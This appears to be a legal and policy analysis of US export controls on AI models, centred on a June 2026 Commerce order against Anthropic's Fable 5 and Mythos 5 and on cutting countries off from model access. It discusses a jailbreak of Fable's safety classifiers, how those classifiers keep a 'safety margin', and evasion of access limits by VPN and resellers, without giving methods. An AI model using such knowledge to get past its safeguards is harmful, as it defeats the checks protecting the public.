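The argument about answers would justify only limited restrictions, though. Most answers contain no controlled technology, because they repeat published information or have nothing to do with controlled goods. The developer could filter out the answers that do contain it and keep serving foreign customers. Rozenshtein accepts that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to argue that the filters don't work well enough. Harvard Law Review adds that an answer the model hasn't written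 yet is at most something a user could access, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

The government could also argue that selling access to a model amounts to releasing its technology, because a Chinese company could use the model's answers to reproduce what it can do. In this process, called distillation, a developer sends someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign companies did this to its models.

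This is a good reason to want a control but a poor reading of the present rules. The copier never gets the weights, and ends up with a different model that behaves somewhat like the original. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. An engineer can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet BIS excludes object code from deemed exports. The comparison works only for foreigners in the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. For users abroad, the better reply is that the developer hasn't sent the model in any form.

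The government may have a stronger argument under the EAR's provision on software keys. Since December 2024, a key that lets someone use a program has needed the same authorisation as the program. A customer's software reaches a model with an API key, which is a kind of password. So if BIS required a licence for the model, it could claim that issuing an API key to a foreign customer needed one too. But the provision seems to be about keys for copies that customers have or are getting, such as a key that renews a subscription to chip-design software. Applying it to online accounts would also contradict the 2014 opinion, which allowed a foreign government to use a program in the cloud without a licence, even though it would have needed one to download the program.

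### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed a bill on this subject by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring reports that it would let BIS regulate remote access to items in addition to exports, reexports and transfers. The sponsors were mainly worried about Chinese companies renting chips, but a power over "items" could probably also cover models. Senators from both parties have introduced their own version. The House bill had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale, and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

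Rozenshtein infers from the vote that the House thought existing law didn't cover foreign use of American software. He may be right about what the members thought, but a vote by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant when it passed ECRA in 2018. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court called a proposal that never became law "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier statute. Members may also vote for a bill to remove doubt, or to push an agency to use a power it already has.

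The Commerce Department's actions are better evidence. BIS told companies for years that cloud services were outside the EAR, and it supported the bill. When the department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies report foreign customers training large AI models, it relied on IEEPA, the emergency statute behind most sanctions, rather than ECRA. These actions suggest that the department's lawyers doubted ECRA gave it the power to regulate cloud access.

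In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its rule on rented computing as a "logical extension" of existing controls, but that rule concerns exported chips. If a model runs in Virginia, BIS has no exported item to attach a condition to. Running the model in Frankfurt would involve exporting its weights, and BIS could require a licence for that export and make the licence depend on who uses the model.

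### Using sanctions law instead

After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can use IEEPA to prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest, including services, even if nothing is exported. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. BIS warned in its 2009 opinion that a cloud company might need a Treasury licence even when it needed none from BIS.

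In 1988 Congress exempted "informational materials", such as books and films, from IEEPA, so the president can't regulate their import or export under that law, even indirectly. In 2020 two federal judges blocked parts of the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok, partly because it would have restricted the videos that users shared. ECRA has no such exemption for informational materials.

An AI developer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials too. The Treasury would probably disagree, because its sanctions rules generally protect only material that already exists when the parties make their deal, and a model writes each answer on request. An answer would then be more like a report a foreign customer commissions than a book it buys. The TikTok rulings don't resolve this, since they concerned material that people made and shared with each other.

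## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For years BIS advised companies that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export. But on 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest AI models. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone that evening. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later, after Anthropic had made promises about its future models. By then no court had ruled on whether he had the power to impose it.

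### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

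Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or take the models off the market, and gave it 90 minutes, Fortune (2026) reported.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required an "individually-validated license" before any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered deemed exports and applied until further notice. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't say why the restrictions were necessary.

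Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the order covered "any foreign national", including the company's own employees. The letter was slightly narrower, because a "foreign person" under the EAR doesn't include permanent residents. A French engineer with a green card could still use the models.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

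Anthropic cut off Americans, which the letter did not order, because the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time."

An online service typically has a customer's email address, payment card details and internet address. These give a rough idea of where someone is, but the letter also covered foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic can't use them to tell a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago from the American at the next desk. Blocking only foreign internet addresses would still have violated the order, and would have needlessly cut off Americans abroad.

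Business customers made this harder. If a law firm builds a research tool on Fable, Anthropic receives requests from the firm's software and may not know which employee typed them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable through their own cloud services.

Anthropic could have built a nationality check, for example by asking users for passports and immigration papers, but not in an evening for a model that it said was available to hundreds of millions of people. Applying for licences wasn't realistic either, since BIS normally takes weeks or months to review a single application. The company's older models, which the letter didn't mention, stayed online.

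The order was easier to apply to Anthropic's own staff, because American employers have to check whether their workers are citizens, permanent residents or visa holders. But it barred some of the people who worked on the models from using them.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused", as quoted by New Kerala (2026). The government then issued the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw, according to Tom's Hardware. Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, writing that it had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation but was now calling a way to access it "not serious".

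Anthropic said that the bypass had exposed nothing special, because weaker models in its tests found the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable finding. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If these tests are right, Chinese intelligence could have done everything described in Amazon's report without Fable.

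Anthropic explained that it sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers therefore reaches harmless work first, and Anthropic said that Amazon's method got no further. It also said that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. It argued that every developer's models have narrow jailbreaks, so the government's standard would stop all new releases if officials applied it to everyone.

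Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, while Sacks worried about what it might give access to. His concern was reasonable, because Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos, and a flaw in its safeguards could be worse than the same flaw in a weaker model's. But to make that case, the government needed evidence that this method could unlock the dangerous abilities, and Lutnick's letter included none.

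Anthropic's account of what the bypass did is the better supported, but its case rests mostly on its own tests, and it had a great deal of money at stake. Its first statement also mentioned only "previously known, minor" vulnerabilities and left out the code for exploiting one of them. Anthropic has some outside support. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, though the firm represented a company that sued over the order. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

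The dispute over whether Amodei refused to cooperate matters less than it seems, because with 90 minutes to "fix or remove" the model, Anthropic could realistically only remove it. Its eventual fix, announced on 30 June, was a newly trained classifier. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had no earlier sign that officials considered Fable a security threat, which is compatible with Amodei turning down the demand when it came.

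### The two powers the letter cited

Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence and a section of ECRA about new technology. Neither clearly supports a licence requirement for every foreigner.

**Military intelligence (15 C.F.R. 744.22(b)).** BIS can send an "is informed" letter under this regulation if it finds an unacceptable risk that the item will be used by, or diverted to, the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, a group that excludes civilian users such as a hospital in Germany.

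The risk of diversion is the best argument for a worldwide requirement. A Chinese intelligence officer can open an account posing as a German, so blocking only users in China wouldn't stop him. BIS reasons similarly when it requires licences for chips going to Malaysia. But the officer could just as well pose as an American, and the letter didn't restrict Americans. It is also hard to see why Anthropic's Canadian employees posed this risk when its American employees did not.

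Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported abilities provide some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But it calls the use of these powers against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, "without precedent". Harvard Law Review says the letter never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

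**Emerging technology (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)).** This part of ECRA lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It has no list of countries, and one example it gives of an interim control is telling a company that it needs a licence. It therefore fits a worldwide letter better.

But it covers technologies the government has already identified through an interagency process, with public notice and a chance to comment. In a letter on 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

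Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that BIS doesn't necessarily consult other departments on "is informed" letters as it does on licence applications. That may justify skipping the review under the military-intelligence regulation, but it is a weak justification under the statute. The government could reply that BIS asked in 2018 for public comments on AI as a possible emerging technology, but that request covered the whole field and came nearly eight years before these models were released.

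Another problem under both powers was that the letter named the models themselves as the controlled items, which Mayer Brown says the Commerce Department had never done before. For AI models, the Diffusion Rule had covered only the weights. The letter also didn't say which item the models were necessary for developing, producing or using, as the EAR's definition of technology requires. That definition does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996 and wasn't written with chatbots in mind.

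Both powers also apply only if using a model counts as an export, and BIS's advice on cloud services contradicts that. The government's position was strongest for foreign employees who could access the weights and weakest for ordinary customers in friendly countries.

BIS had a more orderly option in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list where it can put a new item while it works out a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use this category to publish the technical thresholds that concern it. Every developer would then know which models needed a licence, and the rule would apply to Anthropic's competitors as well.

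### The partial release and GPT-5.6

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and talks continued daily. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick himself. Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks, which helped reduce friction, according to Fortune (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5, without a licence, to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Reddie (2026) describes the recipients as major American companies and government agencies, and Anthropic said they operate and defend critical infrastructure.

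Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. This makes some sense, because only vetted organisations could use Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable. Anthropic could also follow the new arrangement, because it is easy to check whether a customer is on a list, and the letter allowed access for all of a listed organisation's employees, including foreign ones.

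OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, on the same day, but only to a small group of partners. It said the government had requested this limit and that it had told officials who the partners were. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* goes further and calls them "government-approved". OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step towards a wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal" (quoted in Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

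Reports describe a request to OpenAI, not a licence requirement. But OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because it had just seen Lutnick's action against Anthropic.

### What Anthropic gave for the withdrawal

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
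- to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to block the method in Amazon's report, and says the classifier works in more than 99 per cent of cases. When Fable blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. However, the classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging work than before.

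The company also made broader promises to give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. An agreed score would have helped on 12 June, when the company and the government had no common measure of how serious Amazon's finding was.

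Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The specific terms of the commitments are not public, so outsiders can't tell what would count as breaking them.

Anthropic was already cautious with Mythos. By 30 June it no longer needed a licence to give any of its partners access, but that day it restored the model only to the American organisations approved four days earlier. It said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

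The promise about future models went beyond fixing a jailbreak. Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the scheme is not voluntary in practice. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer bypasses the scheme, and that companies now know this, S&P Global reports.

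### Congress and the lawsuit

The four House members asked Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They asked what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and whether other developers would get such letters.

In his testimony, Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the Commerce Department body that assesses models. If Anthropic has reported CAISI's view of the old safeguards correctly, it is unclear what in the government's evaluation justified the order.

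Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler expected more rules on releasing frontier models, but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to strike down the order (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). It argued that the order went beyond what ECRA and IEEPA allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Harvard Law Review notes that Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA protects.

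According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the judge never decided whether the order was lawful. A customer has little reason to keep paying lawyers once it has the model back, and the government could have argued that there was nothing left to decide. An order that lasts less than three weeks is therefore hard to test in court unless the developer sues, and Anthropic had more to gain from negotiating.

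Customers' contracts may not help them much either. Spencer Fane notes that an 18-day outage is longer than those for which suppliers usually give credits, but shorter than those that let a customer cancel. The firm advises companies to cover shutdowns ordered by a government in their contracts and to have another model ready.

### Later releases and rules

The executive order gave officials 60 days, until the start of August, to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The threshold they choose affects how many developers face pressure to show the government their models before release.

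On 1 September Anthropic released successors to both models. It made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1, like its predecessor, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

BIS's rule of November 2026 deleted the entry for model weights but did not settle whether using a model is an export. WilmerHale reads the rule as an exception, for rented AI chips, to BIS's old advice on cloud computing. BIS could have used the rule to write a public control on access to models, with criteria that developers could read in advance, but it did not.

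## Whether a third country could be cut off from AI models

The June order shut out every foreigner at once. The US government isn't publicly known to have ordered American developers to stop serving just one friendly country, such as France or Malaysia. It could probably cut such a country off from the newest models within hours, but people there could keep using models a few months older if they had chips to run them on.

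### Five ways to cut off a country

The table compares five methods of cutting off AI model access for a country that isn't under American sanctions. The entries on speed and visibility are inferences from how officials have used each method so far.

| Method | Legal footing for model access | Speed | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for one country | Weak for models on US servers, good for chips and closed weights | Usually months | Yes, BIS publishes the rule |
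| Entity List entry | The same, and only for named organisations | Weeks to years | Yes, BIS publishes the entry |
| Letter to one developer | Disputed, and no court has ruled | Hours | Only once the service stops |
| Informal request to a developer | Needs none | Hours or days | Perhaps never |
| Conditions on chips and data centres abroad | Good for new chips, disputed for installed ones | Months | They would see the rule but not the licence decisions |

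A country rule or an Entity List entry could stop developers from shipping closed weights to a data centre in Malaysia. Going by BIS's past advice, developers could still let a Malaysian use a model running on a server in Virginia, though a cautious developer might block a listed company anyway.

A letter is quicker and much harder to notice. Days after the June letter, Chris McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that some of its details were still not public. People noticed the letter only because the models became unavailable. If a letter covered one small country, the developer could drop that country from its list of supported places, and the change might look like a business decision.

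Officials need no legal authority to make an informal request, because a company can normally choose where it sells. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, cites the staggered release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as a sign that officials increasingly rely on this kind of coordination. Such requests work because officials might respond to a refusal with a letter. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, made this point publicly in October. But officials would have to ask every leading developer, since one that refused would gain the others' customers.

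Conditions on chips work slowly, but BIS has the clearest authority over them. Suppliers must now warn buyers that supplying large amounts of computing to companies from D:5 countries will need a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Group D:5 follows the State Department's arms embargoes, so an embargo on a new country would bring its companies under the data-centre control without another AI rule from BIS.

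Sanctions would be a firmer basis for stopping online use, but they would require declaring a national emergency, which would be awkward over an ally. Trump did declare one over Canada in February 2025 to justify tariffs.

### When a network gives a government leverage

When two countries trade, each can usually do the other some damage by stopping. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks work differently, because most of the traffic ends up passing through a few hubs. New users join the hub that already has the most connections, which makes it more useful to the next user. Leaving then becomes hard, since a rival hub has to persuade many users to move together.

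A government with legal power over a hub, and domestic institutions that allow it to use that power, can watch what passes through the hub or stop others from using it. Farrell and Newman call these the "panopticon effect" and the "chokepoint effect".

"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 paper by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, compares US power over two networks. In bank messaging, which runs through a Belgian cooperative called SWIFT, the United States could both obtain information and cut other states off, as long as its allies agreed. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 after the EU ordered it to. On the internet, American agencies could make companies hand over information, but in 2019 the government had no institution for cutting another state off.

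The June letter looks a lot like that missing institution, although its legal basis is weak. American developers can also record what foreign users ask, so the government could learn a good deal from those records. Both points are inferences, because the article predates these models.

However, AI models make weaker hubs than SWIFT. A bank needs the messaging system that other banks use, but a lawyer loses nothing by using a different chatbot from her colleagues. Farrell and Newman also say their account is unlikely to apply to commodities that have many suppliers and don't need a network. Models that anyone can download and run come close to fitting that description.

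Cutting off a country through cloud companies would work better than doing so through model developers. A ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on Amazon's servers doesn't depend on an American developer, but Amazon can still stop hosting the model.

### Chips and model access compared

| | AI chips | Model access |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of supply | Nvidia designs most of the best chips and TSMC makes them | A few American companies lead, but many others publish usable models |
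| Ease of monitoring | Inspectors can visit a data centre, but the seller can't see what the chips do | The developer sees every request, but often not who sent it |
| Time to find a substitute | Years | Days for a weaker model, months for an equal one |
| Cost to the sender | Lost chip sales, which American buyers may replace | Lost subscriptions, and doubts among every other foreign customer |

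The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls need physical chokepoints. Officials can trace hardware by serial number and visit the building where it sits. But users of an online model can hide their location with a VPN, which routes traffic through another country, and any American can forward its answers to a foreigner.

That is a good argument about keeping out a determined spy, but it is less convincing about a country, because a hospital can't build its services on borrowed accounts. A developer can also close an account in seconds, whereas Nvidia can't recall a chip it has delivered. So a country that can't buy new chips keeps the ones it has and falls behind over several years, while one that loses access to a model suffers most on the first day, and less as its users find alternatives.

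The cost to the United States of cutting off access to AI models depends on how many countries it cuts off. Anthropic says that 80 per cent of its consumer use is abroad, according to The Straits Times' *AI has granted America vast new powers*, so a lasting ban on all foreigners would wreck much of its business. The United States can afford to cut off one country. When Anthropic, then valued at $183 billion, barred companies under Chinese control in 2025, an executive put the cost in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

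The larger harm is that other countries would wonder whether they would be cut off next. The R Street Institute called the June order an "effective advertisement" for countries to build their own AI, which is the opposite of the American AI Exports Program's purpose.

### What people could use instead

For a country that is cut off, the obvious substitutes are open-weight models, which Epoch AI puts about four months behind the best closed ones. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that the cybersecurity specialists who protested against the June order called Chinese open-weight models "only months behind" the best American ones. They wanted the order lifted, so they had a reason to describe the gap as small, but their estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's.

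Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) predicts that governments will build their own tools, possibly from Chinese code. Beijing can't switch off a copy of a Chinese model that runs on a ministry's own machines, and the ministry's questions don't go to China. But the model may avoid subjects the Chinese government dislikes, and someone could have trained it to misbehave in ways that are hard to detect. Chinese developers could also stop publishing the weights of their best models, leaving everyone else with the last free version.

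Europe's main alternative is Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models. It has generally been behind the best American and Chinese developers, and it depends on Nvidia for chips. In 2025 it announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Running a local copy takes less hardware than one might expect. A model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each takes up 500 GB, and a server with eight H200s has 1,128 GB of memory. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800s produced about 14,800 tokens a second while serving its customers. Suppose a country has a million civil servants, and each needs 20,000 tokens of answers a day:

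**20 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 14,800 = about 16 servers**

Most of them work the same hours, so this estimate assumes five times as many servers. That makes 80 servers with 640 chips, or about $32 million at the $50,000 per chip used earlier. The real cost would be higher, because the servers also have to process the questions, and programmers who run AI agents all day use far more tokens than this. Most governments could still afford it, but they would need to buy the chips before a dispute started, because Washington could hold up the order after that.

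### When a few months matter

A lag in getting new models matters most to people whose adversaries already have them. In an example from The Straits Times, an attacker has version 5 of a model and the defender has version 4. If the attacker finds just one more flaw with version 5, the attacker gets in. The lag is a milder problem for AI researchers and software companies, whose competitors can work faster with the newer model.

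It matters much less for translating documents, summarising medical records or answering questions about benefits, because a model that was good enough for this in April is still good enough in August. For these tasks the trouble comes from switching models, since a hospital has to test the replacement before relying on it.

June was an easy test because most customers could switch to Anthropic's older models. An order covering every American model would have been far more disruptive.

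*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. Those alternatives may have weakened the case for the restriction, but the government lifted the order after getting promises from Anthropic, so the reversal could also mean that the pressure worked.

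### Email at a court and a refinery

Two disputes over ordinary Microsoft services show how a cut-off can spread beyond its target. In February 2025 Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. That May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to a Swiss provider.

Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of Khan, the sanctioned official. Both accounts may be true, since one is about Khan and the other about the court. It is unclear who disconnected him. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

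In the second case, Microsoft suspended services to a company without an American order. In July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. EU sanctions have no force in India, but within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, complaining that it had also lost access to its own data, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

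Microsoft had promised European customers in April 2025 that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services in Europe. That promise offers some protection, but customers also need the service to stay on while the court decides. Anthropic turned its models off the same evening and then negotiated.

### Access by country since July 2026

Developers already exclude whole countries under their own rules. Anthropic's terms cite "legal, regulatory, and security risks", according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China either, and that this encouraged Alibaba, Baidu and others to develop their own models.

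In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to ban employees of Russian companies wherever they worked. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared Anthropic's country lists from May and November and found them identical. The rules exclude anyone in an unsupported country, companies registered there and their staff abroad, and companies controlled by people or organisations from such a country.

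Enforcement seems to have become stricter. During the June shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship, HSF Kramer notes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that by the autumn some users said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they showed a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required approval for outside services that connect users directly to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). This should make it harder to get access through a reseller.

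Once these checks let developers tell nationalities apart, an order against one nationality would no longer require shutting out Americans too, as it did in June.

Location-based restrictions can also cut off a whole city by mistake. In November people in Zaporizhzhia, which Ukraine holds, found that Claude was no longer available. Glavcom's *Anthropic обмежив доступ до Claude у прифронтових регіонах України* reports that journalists couldn't reach it through either of the two internet providers they tested, but could with a VPN. The outlet says Anthropic had removed five Ukrainian regions from its list of supported regions that month without separating occupied areas from the rest. This seems to conflict with Meduza's finding that the list hadn't changed. Perhaps the exclusions were older and Anthropic had only then started to enforce them.

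There is no sign that the US government ordered any of this. But a Ukrainian newspaper and a Russian one disagree about whether a public list changed, so outsiders would have little chance of detecting a private request behind such a change.

### How governments reacted

Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said in June that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting. AI was already a source of tension among G7 leaders when they met at Evian, France, the following week.

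The best-known policies came before the order, so they can't be reactions to it. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. Bracy reports that Canada had published an AI strategy the week before, promising more choice of AI tools. The shutdown probably made both easier to defend.

There is less evidence that governments have bought or built anything because of it, and six months is a short time to build a data centre. Most of the efforts already under way to replace American products involve office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved its email off Microsoft in 2025, and France plans to replace Zoom and Teams in government with its own video service by 2027. Most of Europe's larger AI projects run on Nvidia chips. JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened in Germany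 in 2025, has about 24,000 of them. These projects make Europe less dependent on American models but leave it dependent on American hardware, although hardware already installed would keep running after a dispute.

### France, Malaysia and Russia

What follows is mostly inference, since nobody has tried it on the first two countries.

**France**, a treaty ally, needs no American licence for AI chips. To cut off all French users from AI models, Washington would have to send letters or requests to several developers, on weak legal grounds, and would invite the EU to restrict American digital services in return. Washington would more likely act without an announcement, for example by keeping French companies off lists of approved users like the one for Mythos 5 in June. It could do that indefinitely.

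The Straits Times compares this to the F-22, a fighter the United States kept for itself while selling allies the F-35. It also notes that the United States stopped helping Britain's nuclear weapons programme after the Second World War and resumed cooperation once Britain had technology of its own. If that pattern holds, France's best protection is for Mistral to stay close to the frontier, even if few people use its models.

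**Malaysia** is easier to pressure because its local companies now need US licences for chips, and US officials could leave their applications unanswered. A full cut-off would still require the US to pressure AI developers, who would lose less by cutting off Malaysia than by cutting off France.

Malaysia could fall back on Chinese open-weight models and the chips it has already installed. It has also considered running such models on Chinese chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would run DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later, and the trade ministry said the project was private. Malaysia evidently didn't want to provoke Washington, but it would have less reason to hold back if it had already lost access to American models.

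The American arms embargo on Russia doesn't by itself forbid a company to offer a chatbot there. Developers' own rules are the main barrier to access. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026) names Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen as also missing from Anthropic's list of supported countries. A company can keep excluding a country after the US government has eased some of the policy behind the exclusion. Syria was still missing in November, although the State Department had dropped it from its own list of barred countries on 1 October.

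Russians still get around the ban, but less than they did. Ivan Kopylov of the Russian company MWS AI estimated that Anthropic had blocked or sent for checks almost 90 per cent of active Russian accounts, and that fewer than 5 per cent of the people who submitted documents passed, according to UA.News' *Майже 90% російських користувачів втратили доступ до Claude*. Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, and Kopylov's company sells AI services itself. Russian firms now buy access to foreign models through middlemen. One reseller puts that market at 100 to 150 million roubles a month (very roughly $1 million to $2 million), which is tiny for a country of more than 140 million people.
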